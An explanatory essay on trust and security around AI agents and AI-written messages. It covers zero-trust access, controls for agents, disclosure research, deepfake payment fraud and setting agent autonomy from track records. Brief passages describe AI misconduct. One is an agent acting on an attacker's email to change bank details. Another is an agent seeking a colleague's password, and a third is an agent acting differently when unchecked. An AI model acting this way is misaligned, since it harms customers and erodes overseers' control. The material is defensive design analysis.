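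Suppose the billing agent asks to read the March invoices. Software between the agent and the database, called an enforcement point, intercepts the request. A policy engine checks the request against the company's rules, and may consider the agent's identity, the state of its machine, the time and the agent's previous behaviour. If the rules permit the request, the system opens a connection for that session, with no more access than the task needs. The agent would need separate permission to read payroll records.

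Under zero trust, software makes the access decisions, so nobody has to form a low opinion of a colleague. The same rules can cover the chief executive's laptop, a programmer's laptop and an AI agent. This may help, since the workers in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment mainly resented limits that their employer had chosen. Kirlappos and Sasse warn that treating trustworthy employees as if they were untrustworthy makes security more expensive to enforce and encourages people to break the rules. A company that adopts zero trust should therefore explain that it is guarding against stolen accounts and faulty software.

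Security controls can require staff to log in more often and give a second proof of identity, such as a code on their phone. NIST reports that some people accept this readily when the process is simple, while others resent using their own phones or feel that their employer is constantly watching them. The burden is greatest for short tasks. In a study of logging in at work, Sasse and co-authors cite earlier research in which people would not spend a minute logging in to a system they needed for only a couple of minutes.

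The policy engine will also refuse legitimate requests, and a person then has to change the rules. If that takes weeks, staff will share logins, as they did at the multinational. An outage in one component can lock people out of systems that still work. NIST recommends collecting as much information as possible about devices, network traffic and access requests, which adds to the records an employer holds about its staff. NIST acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had rigorously studied how people behave under such a system.

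Agents are better suited to zero trust than people are, because software can prove its identity for every request without becoming tired or annoyed. A company could require that of its agents and let staff stay logged in for a working day, with a new login only when they open something especially sensitive.

### Comparing controls for agents

Companies can choose among five main controls. A sandbox is a closed environment where the agent works on copies, with little or no access to anything outside. Narrow permissions limit which systems and data the agent can reach. A list of allowed actions names the commands it may run without asking. With automatic checks, software assesses each action individually, and with human prompts, a person does.

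| Control | Protection | Upkeep | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits damage outside it, whatever the cause, but not faults in work that people copy out | Building realistic copies and keeping them current | Rare until the agent needs something outside |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage from any mistake or attack | Updating access as tasks change | Rare if access fits the task, long delays if not |
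| List of allowed actions | Weak if it includes commands that can do almost anything | Frequent additions and corrections | A prompt or refusal for anything not listed |
| Automatic check | Stops most dangerous actions but misses some | Occasional tuning | Few false alarms |
| Human prompts | Poor when there are many, better when they are few and informative | Very little | Constant if they cover every action |

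Staff can undermine each of these controls. They can copy real customer data into the sandbox, lend the agent a login, add a broad rule to the list, switch off the automatic check or approve prompts without reading them. But sandboxes and narrow permissions, once in place, rarely get in the way of someone whose task fits inside them. The list and the prompts interrupt people all day, so they use up far more of the compliance budget.

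Permissions and automatic checks also work well together, because permissions can reduce the damage from each harmful action while checks reduce the number of harmful actions. Suppose an agent with full access to the billing database takes 10,000 actions a year, and ten of them are harmful and cost $20,000 each. The expected loss is $200,000. An automatic check that stops 89% of harmful actions reduces it to $22,000. If the agent can instead only read the database, and each harmful action then costs $500, the expected loss is $5,000 without the check and $550 with it. Spending two hours a month updating the permissions would cost $1,440 a year at $60 an hour.

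An agent that has to change the live database needs more than read-only access. The company can still restrict it to the tables involved, withdraw its access when the task ends, and have a person approve the change. The risk tiers described earlier can help the company decide how many approval prompts the remaining risk requires.

### What Nuro and Gusto do

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three companies combine these controls. Vorwerck writes for Anthropic, which sells the automatic check they use and benefits from publicity about satisfied customers. The article doesn't report how much damage agents did at any of the companies before or after the change. It is more useful as a description of working arrangements than as evidence that they are safe.

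At the self-driving company Nuro, engineers hated approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. Before Anthropic released auto mode, the engineer Kai Zhou built a substitute. A small AI model checked each action, approved the routine 90%, and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. If an agent took 200 actions a day, people would have to decide on only 20. Zhou's prototype shows that a workaround can spare engineers most prompts and still address the security department's concerns. He dropped it once auto mode did the same job.

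Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders, so the automatic check applies only to the rest. Zhou switches back to approving actions himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him. He leaves other agents running overnight on research that has a clear numerical measure of success. One ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes, which his team still had to review.

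Some engineers at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, were tempted to switch off permission prompts entirely. The company's agents send requests to outside tools through an intermediary that inspects them and grants only limited permissions, so the automatic check is a second safeguard. Chad Kunsman, an engineer there, uses the check for most of his work but verifies each action by hand when an agent is changing live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. His choice fits the idea of a compliance budget, because someone who rarely sees a prompt can read each one carefully.

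The third company, Garner Health, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees. Evan Magnussen, who manages the engineering platform, described curating lists of allowed actions by hand as tedious, and the system still rejected commands that combined several approved ones. He has had to adjust the automatic check only once. He set it never to approve messages to other people, such as emails, because he does not want an agent to communicate with others for him.

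## Handling messages and documents that AI may have written

Magnussen won't let agents send messages for him, but many people let AI write theirs. Researchers use the term AI-mediated communication for messages between people that an AI system has written, changed or sent on someone's behalf. The term covers a message whose spelling an AI corrected as well as a status report that an agent compiled and emailed while its user slept.

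The recipient of such a message may doubt its content (whether it is any good and whether the sender means it) or the sender's identity (whether the person it names really sent it). Guessing whether AI wrote the message would not settle either doubt. Suppose the programmer who looks after the billing job gets an email in the finance chief's name, asking her to put a new bank account number on every invoice from Monday. It hardly matters that a chatbot wrote part of the email if the finance chief sent it, but if a thief sent it and she makes the change, customers will pay the thief, however natural the prose.

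### Where the suspicion comes from

Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on their profiles. Participants who believed that people had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as those who believed that an AI system had written them all. Trust fell only among participants who thought they were seeing a mixture, and only for the hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written.

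In an office, some colleagues write everything themselves, some paste in whatever a chatbot gives them, and others do something in between, so readers may wonder how much of any message AI wrote.

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people discuss a problem over a chat app that offered ready-made replies. People who used more of these replies came across as more cooperative, but partners gave worse ratings to people they suspected of using them. Suspicions can be wrong, so some of the worse ratings presumably went to people who had typed every word themselves.

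Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes experiments in which people trusted their partners less, treated them less fairly and cooperated less when they knew that an AI was deciding for the partner. Everyone ended up worse off. When people were unsure whether an AI was involved, they behaved normally, and often secretly used the AI themselves. General uncertainty about who uses AI may therefore do little harm until people suspect a particular person.

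### What an admission costs the sender

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested what happens when senders admit to using AI. In all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total, people who disclosed AI use lost trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

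Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as a note that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed it, but trust still fell. Trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who liked technology and thought AI accurate reacted less strongly, but they still trusted the AI user less.

Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use. This gives staff a reason to be honest, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Suppose a colleague's trust in a sender falls by 18% if she admits using AI and by 30% if she is exposed. Keeping quiet is then better for her reputation as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%, and for most internal memos it is far lower.

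Workers seem to understand that using AI can hurt their reputation. PsyPost describes a study in which 497 participants imagined doing a task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool. When 1,215 other people rated descriptions of employees, they gave worse ratings to those who had received help from AI.

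USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes research by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers, who found that workers who mistrust their organization are less open about using AI. A company whose workers mistrust it will therefore know less about where AI is used in its work, which makes it harder to decide what to check.

In many of these experiments, people judged strangers, or imaginary employees, on a few lines of description. A colleague's five-year record probably outweighs one remark about a chatbot. The results apply best to new hires, job applicants, suppliers and anyone else the reader knows mainly through their writing.

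### How supervisors treat a report when AI helped

Samuel Meyers and Yochanan Bigman of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Roman Briker of the WHU business school in Germany examined what people do as well as what they say in six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site *Hayadan*, reports that five were economic games in which participants decided whether to trust another person and could gain or lose real money. In the sixth, academic advisers assessed real work by graduate students.

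In an experiment described in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026), employees had a 68% chance of earning their supervisor's trust in their report if they had worked unaided and a 24% chance if they had used AI. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but did not base their decision on the quality of the work.

The fall from 68% to 24% is much bigger than the 16% to 20% that Schilke and Reimann found, partly because the measures differ. A small change of opinion can switch a supervisor's answer from yes to no, but would move it by only a point on a rating scale. The difference in measures doesn't explain the whole gap, though. If supervisors' willingness to trust follows a bell curve, the whole curve shifted by about 1.2 standard deviations, which is a lot for one fact about how somebody worked.

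Some of the distrust may be reasonable. AI systems still make things up, and a supervisor who has been misled before may doubt the report without thinking less of its author. But Schilke and Reimann found that people's loss of trust in AI users went beyond a general dislike of algorithms, so some of the distrust seems to be directed at the person.

Distrust also takes up the supervisor's time. If she spends half an hour rechecking every report she does not trust, rechecking takes her an average of 1.6 hours for ten unaided reports and 3.8 hours for ten AI-assisted ones. When both sets of reports are equally good, the extra 2.2 hours are wasted.

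Supervisors still trusted AI users less when the organization merely permitted AI. Blizovsky reports that this penalty was no longer statistically significant when the organization explicitly encouraged AI use, but Tangermann writes that it persisted. Both may be describing the same numbers, because a smaller penalty can remain without being statistically significant. Encouragement probably helps, but it would be unwise to promise staff that it removes the penalty.

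### Why a polished message says less about its author

Before chatbots, a careful message took effort, so readers could learn something about the writer from it. Suppose half of a manager's staff are conscientious. Back then, 80% of them would have written a thorough handover note before going on leave, compared with 20% of the careless staff. A thorough note therefore meant an 80% chance that its author was conscientious. Now suppose AI makes such notes so easy that 90% of the conscientious staff and 70% of the careless staff produce them. The chance falls to 56%, only slightly above the 50% for staff overall. The manager can put less weight on a thorough note without thinking ill of anyone. Conscientious staff lose the most, because their notes used to set them apart.

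In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found this effect in data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Employers used to pay a good deal more for applicants who had tailored their application to the job, but stopped doing so after large language models arrived. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. The most able fifth of workers won jobs 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth won them 14% more often. These figures come from a model and concern ability more than character, but the same reasoning applies.

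In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up to their earlier paper, Schilke and Reimann divide the loss of trust into three parts. They analysed people's written answers about AI use and then ran an experiment with invented scenarios. Disclosing AI use made the work seem less typical of how people do such jobs. It also made the author seem less committed, as if she had avoided effort, and less authentic, because the result might not reflect her own judgement. The paper gives the example of a human resources manager who uses ChatGPT to shortlist candidates. The tool may be quick and objective, but her colleagues may feel that she has avoided work she should do herself.

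Doubts about whether using AI is normal will probably fade as everyone uses it, but doubts about a sender's commitment may not, since writing a message now takes less effort. A sender can address doubts about commitment by including something that took effort or that the reader can check. A manager learns more from "I phoned both customers on Tuesday, and the second one still has the wrong total" than from a page of well-organized bullet points.

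How much AI authorship matters depends on the message. In a study of 1,100 US professionals in the *International Journal of Business Communication*, summarized by HR Dive, more than 80% considered supervisors sincere when AI had given only light help, such as with grammar, but between 40% and 52% did when AI had done much of the writing. People readily accepted AI help with routine information such as meeting reminders, and minded it more in messages about relationships. A supervisor who lets AI draft the shift schedule but writes the congratulations herself gets most of the time saving with little risk of seeming insincere.

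### Workslop and who pays for it

Doubting a message's content is justified whenever the sender passes on AI output that nobody has thought about. Data scientists at Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, which sells online coaching, coined the word "workslop" for such output (MacLellan, 2025). According to Quartz's *'You've been workslopped'*, 40% of the 1,150 full-time US employees they surveyed had received some in the past month, and each instance took nearly two hours to deal with.

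The survey also asked how people felt about the sender. The Decoder reports that 53% were annoyed and 22% offended. About half thought the sender less creative, capable or reliable than before, and 42% trusted the sender less. One in three wanted to work with that person less in future. So in addition to the recipient losing an afternoon, the sender loses some standing and may never find out.

The researchers put the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee, and at more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But $186 a month for every employee would total about $22 million a year. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of employees who receive workslop, which makes the average across all staff about $75 a month.

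Even the $75 figure is uncertain, because it depends on memory. Respondents had to recall the past month, decide which of the bad work had come from an AI, and estimate how long each piece had taken to sort out. Someone who already disliked a colleague may have been quicker to call his report workslop, so some of the lost trust may have come before the workslop. Offices also produced plenty of poor work before 2022, and only the increase can fairly be attributed to AI. BetterUp also benefits when companies believe they have a problem with how their people work together.

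Later surveys suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. Zety, a résumé company, surveyed 1,000 US workers in 2026, and more than half said that a manager had sent them workslop. 85% of respondents said that this lowers their trust in the manager, but Zety defined workslop as work that lacked accuracy, substance or proper review, which made that answer likely. SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026) covered workers' own output. It found that 41% of workers used AI at work and that 44% of those described their own output as "AI slop", which comes to about 18% of all workers. That is compatible with 40% having received workslop, since one sender can reach many people.

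Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, complained of employees' "slop grenades" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*). He said AI helped people produce more, but colleagues had to spend longer fixing the results. *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (Herrera, 2026) reports a warning that poor AI output can also damage a company's decisions, because people build on it.

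Workslop spreads because the person who creates it leaves the work of fixing it to someone else. A sender might save an hour by forwarding an unread AI report that takes her colleague two hours to sort out, so the company loses an hour overall. Sending the report back would change her incentive, while checking every document for signs of AI would not. If the recipient stops after five minutes and returns it with a note that it leaves out which customers are affected, the recipient loses only five minutes and the sender has to do the work. A manager can help by making it normal to return unfinished work, including the manager's own.

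### Bans on AI-written internal messages

Tangermann describes the head of a technology recruiting company who received so many obviously AI-generated messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, that she banned them from internal communication. Another chief executive, who stayed anonymous, threatened to fire the next person who sent unedited ChatGPT text.

It is easy to sympathize with a ban on AI-written messages, because people read a colleague's message partly to find out what the colleague thinks, and a chatbot's paragraph doesn't reveal that. In a small company where all the staff know one another, a ban may work simply because people feel embarrassed to break it.

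In a larger group, somebody has to decide who broke the rule. Suppose 100 people each send 20 messages a day, 1,500 of them written without AI, and the company scans them all with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing. It would produce 15 false accusations every working day. Scanning messages is also a form of electronic monitoring, with the harm to morale described earlier. A detector doesn't help when a sender puts a chatbot's thinking into her own words, or when someone writing in a second language has her own ideas and uses a chatbot to help with the grammar.

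A rule about the messages themselves would be easier to apply than a rule about AI use. A company could ask staff to keep internal messages to five sentences or fewer and to include their own recommendation, and managers could quickly see whether they had. The rule would also cover long-winded messages written without AI.

### When the sender is an impostor

Doubts about identity call for a different response, and the best-known case shows how a careful person can be deceived. In early 2024, Hong Kong police reported that a finance employee at a multinational had received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a confidential transaction. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call where he saw and heard the financial officer and several other colleagues. The fraudsters had faked all of them using existing recordings. He made 15 transfers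 to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud when he contacted head office. In May, the engineering firm Arup confirmed that it was the company involved.

The employee asked the right question but made the mistake of looking for the answer in a call that the fraudsters had set up. Because they controlled the meeting, the extra faces on the screen added no independent evidence.

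In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received messages and then a phone call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and who wanted help with a secret acquisition, Bloomberg reported. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A question like that works well when someone thinks of it, but a company cannot count on every employee having a recent conversation to ask about, or the confidence to question the boss.

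Most impersonation doesn't require convincing fake video. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints in 2024 about business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a business email account to redirect payments. Reported losses came to about $2.8 billion, an average of roughly $129,000 per complaint. This kind of fraud is much older than such video, and the figures don't show how many cases involved AI. But AI has made bad grammar and an unfamiliar voice less useful as warning signs, so staff who learned to rely on them are now easier to fool.

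### Confirming through a separate channel

The defence against this kind of fraud is to confirm the request through a channel the message did not supply. When the billing programmer gets the email about the new bank account, she looks up the finance chief in the company directory and calls him, rather than replying or ringing the number under the signature. She asks what he wants changed and waits for him to give the account number, because a busy person may say yes to a number read out to him. If he knows nothing about it, she reports the email. For a supplier's bank details, she would call the phone number in the signed contract, since a thief with access to the supplier's email could already have sent her a false one.

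The method works because an impostor has to control two channels at once. It should keep working as fakes improve, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a flaw in a video. It would probably have saved Arup's money, since contact with head office eventually revealed the fraud.

The expected-loss rule justifies requiring a phone call to confirm some requests. Suppose a call takes two people five minutes each, which costs $10 at $60 an hour, and stops 90% of frauds that would otherwise cost the FBI's average of $129,000. The call then pays for itself if more than about one request in 11,600 is fraudulent. Many companies change suppliers' bank details at most a few hundred times a year, so confirming every change would cost them no more than a few thousand dollars a year.

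If ten people each receive 30 messages a day, confirming every message with a call would take 50 of the team's 80 working hours. People would also start to say yes on these calls without thinking, as they do with approval prompts, even when the call mattered. For ordinary messages, a company login on the chat system already gives reasonable assurance about who is writing. A thief can hijack an account but gains little by faking messages of this kind.

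A call is worth requiring before paying a new recipient, changing bank details, or granting a request for a password, login code or new access. Requests for passwords, codes and access are easy to overlook because no money moves, but an impostor who persuades the help desk to reset an employee's password can then send requests from a genuine account. A second person should also have to release any payment above a fixed amount, whoever requested it.

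Fraudsters often claim that a request is urgent or confidential, as they did at Arup, so the rule should say that neither is a reason to skip the call and that no executive can waive it. A rule that covers everybody also makes the call easier to place, because a junior accountant who rings the finance chief on her own initiative implies that his email looked suspicious. People may also resent the call less when a rule requires it, as with the minimum in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment.

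AI agents need the rule that account changes must be confirmed by phone at least as much as people do. An agent that processes supplier emails may read an attacker's request to update an account number and treat it as part of its job. It should hold the change until a person has called the supplier to confirm it. The agent should not be able to mark the call as done, and the person should take the phone number from the company's own records, not from the agent's summary of the email.

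### Which disclosure rule to adopt

Employers can confirm by phone who sent a message, but they still have to decide whether staff must disclose that AI helped write it. In an article from the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann discuss leaving disclosure to the individual or requiring it of everyone, and they recommend building a culture in which AI use is normal and legitimate. Some employers instead hold the sender responsible for the content, regardless of the tools used.

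| Rule | What it does for the recipient | What it does to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Little, because silence could mean anything | Honest people lose trust, and others lose it only if someone exposes them |
| Mandatory disclosure | More, if people comply | Trust still falls, and people who hide AI use risk a larger fall |
| Responsibility for content, whatever the tool | Someone to send bad work back to | No automatic penalty, but no excuse for errors either |

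Voluntary disclosure is the weakest option because it penalizes people who are open about using AI, while colleagues who say nothing keep the credit, even when the work is equally good. Schilke and Reimann warn in their 2026 paper that such a penalty can encourage people to hide their AI use. A company that adopts the policy because it seems relaxed may end up knowing less about its own use of AI than if it had never raised the subject.

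Mandatory disclosure at least treats everyone alike. It might eventually make labels so common that nobody reacts to them, much as people in the Airbnb experiment did not mind AI-written profiles when they thought every profile was written by AI. But this is unproven, and Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell under compulsory disclosure too. Enforcing the rule also poses the same problem as enforcing a ban, because the employer has to work out who used AI without disclosing it.

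*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested labels disclosing AI use on news articles with 40 readers. Trust fell when the label gave a detailed account of how AI had contributed, but not when it was a single line. Many of the readers still wanted the detail. The study is small, and colleagues have a different relationship with each other than newspaper readers have with a writer, but a one-line label with more detail on request would be easy to try.

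Making senders responsible for content addresses workslop most directly, since workslop does harm whether or not it is labeled as AI-written. Under this rule, a programmer who sends an incident report vouches for every figure in it and can no more blame the AI for an error than blame a spreadsheet. The experiments on disclosure did not test such a rule, so the case for it rests on its simplicity and on reasoning from the surveys. The rule works only where people send bad work back.

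A sensible default is to hold senders responsible for everything they send and to require disclosure of AI use only when it would change what the recipient does. A client may want to check the footnotes in a consultant's report more closely. A job applicant may want to challenge an AI-made assessment, and a reviewer of safety calculations needs to know which ones no engineer has worked through. The default would also require disclosure when an agent sends a message that no one has read. "Nobody has read this yet" is more useful than "AI helped to write this", because the recipient then knows that the message still needs checking and that she may be the first person to check it.

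If the company wants people to use AI, it also has to say so. In the study by Meyers and colleagues, permission was not enough to protect employees, and explicit encouragement came closer to doing so. SHRM found that workers were more engaged and committed where employers took an open approach to AI, although those employers are probably good to work for in other ways too. Encouragement will increase the volume of AI-written material, so employees also need to have a duty to vouch for what they produce with AI. A manager can make both points by mentioning that she drafted the quarterly plan with AI, and then answering questions about it without looking anything up.

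## Widening or narrowing an agent's freedom as evidence comes in

Suppose the billing agent has worked for a month with a person approving every change to the live database. It has finished 300 tasks, and none has gone wrong. The programmer wants to drop the approvals, but the accountant doesn't. They can settle part of the disagreement with arithmetic, but first they have to agree on how much freedom is being proposed.

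### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy by how far its developers intend it to work without the user. They describe five levels, each with a different role for the user.

| Level | The user's role | What this would mean for the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer repairs the script, and the agent helps when she asks |
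| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks her which customers have special terms |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, and stops only for passwords, obstacles and risky changes |
| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A capable agent can work at level 1, and a weaker one can work at level 5 if its task is narrow and simple. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day with nobody watching.

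A company can therefore adjust both what an agent can reach and how closely people supervise it, but supervision can't fully replace limits on access. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five levels, points out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorized it, so approving a deletion does not make the records recoverable. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. Narrow access is often the cheapest of these controls.

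Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by first running it on test tasks with no help. If it doesn't succeed often enough, a person starts approving or rejecting its actions, then answers its questions, and so on until it does. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach the threshold. This is a reasonable way to find out how much help an agent needs, but it counts all failures equally. If the threshold were 90%, an agent that passes 95% of billing tasks unaided would reach level 5, even if its failures included wiping the customer table. A company also has to consider how much damage each failure would do, and it can set a different level for each kind of action.

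### What 300 clean tasks show

An agent that fails each task with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 5%, and it is lower still for agents that fail more often. After 300 tasks without a failure, statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent's true failure rate is below about 1%.

The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 ÷ *n* after *n* tasks without a failure. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, but advised using it only when *n* is above 30.

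If a failure would cost $50,000, a 1% failure rate means an expected loss of $500 per task. A $2 check that catches 90% of failures could then prevent $450 of that loss, so the programmer's clean month does not justify dropping the check.

She could fairly reply that 1% is the worst rate the record allows, not the most likely one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, make this objection to the rule of three and recommend combining the record with what people already knew. Suppose an earlier version of the agent had failed once in 1,000 similar tasks, and the team gives that experience full weight. After 300 more clean tasks, the team's best estimate is one failure in 1,300, and the expected loss falls from $500 to about $38. The check still prevents about $35 of that loss for $2, so the accountant is right at either rate.

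Winkler and colleagues give a personal example of how a cautious figure can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the false-positive rate was set at the rule of three's upper limit, but 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. The cautious figure overstated the test's error rate and so made the alarm look less serious than it was. A team that assumes the worst about how often its automatic check raises false alarms will likewise take it too lightly when the check finally blocks something.

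For deciding when to drop a check, though, the upper limit is a useful strict standard. If *d* is the catch rate, *L* the loss from a failure and *c* the cost of the check, the number of clean tasks needed is 3 × *d* × *L* ÷ *c*. For a $2 check that catches 90% of failures:

| Loss from one failure | Clean tasks needed | Time at 300 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 68 | A week |
| $500 | 675 | Just over two months |
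| $5,000 | 6,750 | Nearly two years |
| $50,000 | 67,500 | Almost 19 years |

No team will wait 19 years, so when failures are expensive, it makes more sense to reduce the loss from each one than to wait for a longer record. If the billing team limited each run to 50 invoices and kept a tested backup, a failure would cost $500 instead of $50,000, and two months of clean work would be enough.

The record also has to account for failures that reviewers missed. If they notice only 15% of failures, 300 tasks without a known failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 7%. Someone usually notices a $50,000 failure, but a small one may go unnoticed, so a team should correct its record using the catch rate it measured with planted errors. It should also wait before counting a task as clean. A repair to the billing job shouldn't count as clean until customers have received the bills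 and had time to complain.

### When a clean record stops counting

This arithmetic assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. People tend to give a new agent easy work, so its first 300 tasks may include few of the cases where it would fail. Tasks from March include no year-end invoices. And if all 300 tasks were invoices from one batch, produced by one script, they are closer to one test than to 300.

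The model and its permissions must also stay the same. Feng and colleagues include this condition in their proposed autonomy certificate, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover only a particular model, set of tools and working environment. Giving the agent a new tool that can change a database, for example, could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again. A minor change might get a quicker review.

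A company can do something similar without an outside body. The billing team could write down the model version, the agent's access and the level it has for each kind of action, and review the arrangement when any of these changes. But if the supplier replaces the model every two months, the record for any one version never exceeds 600 tasks, so the upper limit on the failure rate never falls below 0.5%. The team can recover some of the lost evidence by having the new version redo several hundred old tasks on a copy of the database before it works on the real one.

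Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone checks its work, which no company can take for granted.

When a team drops a check, its record of the agent's performance also grows more slowly, because the team no longer sees most of the failures the check would have caught. Reviewing a random tenth of the tasks still provides some evidence for a tenth of the work.

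### How experienced users supervise

People who use agents a lot do loosen their supervision, though probably not by doing this kind of calculation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on how people supervised Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%.

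Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and intervening when needed. That puts them somewhere between levels 4 and 5, since they no longer approve much but can do more than switch the agent off.

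The most experienced users were an unusual group. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise in automatic approval may also reflect people changing a default setting that annoyed them, and adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

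It's also unclear how much the interruptions improve safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A few interruptions may have involved dangerous actions, but most sound like ordinary steering. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a table takes less than a second. Watching and interrupting is a good way to supervise work that the company can undo, but it can't replace approval for changes to the live billing database.

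Figures from Anthropic's own staff are closer to what calibrated trust should look like, with supervision easing as results improved. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, a version of Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff work for the company that makes the agent.

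Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The company benefits from this conclusion because it sells agents, and the claim is hard to test with data on how people use agents. It further concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anything safer. Its test of paid reviewers, who refused few dangerous commands, is better evidence against mandatory approval than the usage data.

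### Signs of too little trust and too much

A team without careful records can still notice signs that its checking no longer matches the risk, though each of the usual signs also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests wait days for a reviewer | Too little trust: too many harmless requests need approval | A reviewer is on leave |
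| Two checks stop the same errors | Too little trust: one of them is redundant | The second catches rare errors that the log is too short to include |
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | Too little trust: the checks cover work that is safe | Reviewers have stopped reading |
| Reviewers comment and reject less | Too much trust: their attention has slipped | The agent has improved |
| Customers find the errors | Too much trust: the checks are too light or too hasty | Nobody inside the company could have seen the error |

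A review queue can grow long even when agents submit only slightly more changes than reviewers can read. If agents submit 42 changes a day and reviewers can read 40, the backlog grows by two a day. After 60 working days, a new change waits three days for a reviewer. Programmers who are waiting will probably find a friendlier reviewer.

Duplicate checks are easy to test if the log records which check stopped each error. Two checks that each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if their misses are independent, but only 60% if they miss the same errors.

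Near-universal approval is the most ambiguous sign, because the company may be requiring approval for too many harmless actions, or reviewers may be trusting the agent too much. These problems often occur together, and each makes the other worse. The company can plant errors to check whether reviewers are still reading.

Customers' complaints are the most reliable sign of too much trust, but a falling error total can hide an increase in them. Suppose that in March reviewers found nine billing errors and customers found one, and in June each group found four. The share of errors that reached customers rose from 10% to 50%, even though the total fell from ten to eight.

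A single failure usually changes the estimated failure rate less than it changes how people feel about the agent. One failure in 300 tasks raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%. The cause of the failure often matters more. If the agent misread a date, the team can fix the instructions and add a test. If it went looking for someone else's password, the team should take away its access the same day, even if the other 299 tasks went well. The restriction should apply to the kind of action that failed. Requiring approval again for edits to comments, for example, would not have prevented either failure.

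### Why checks added after an accident tend to stay

In December 2025, a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, in one region. The *Financial Times* attributed the fault to an AI coding agent. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon blamed user error, saying that a role had the wrong permissions and that this could have happened with any tool. It confirmed that it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

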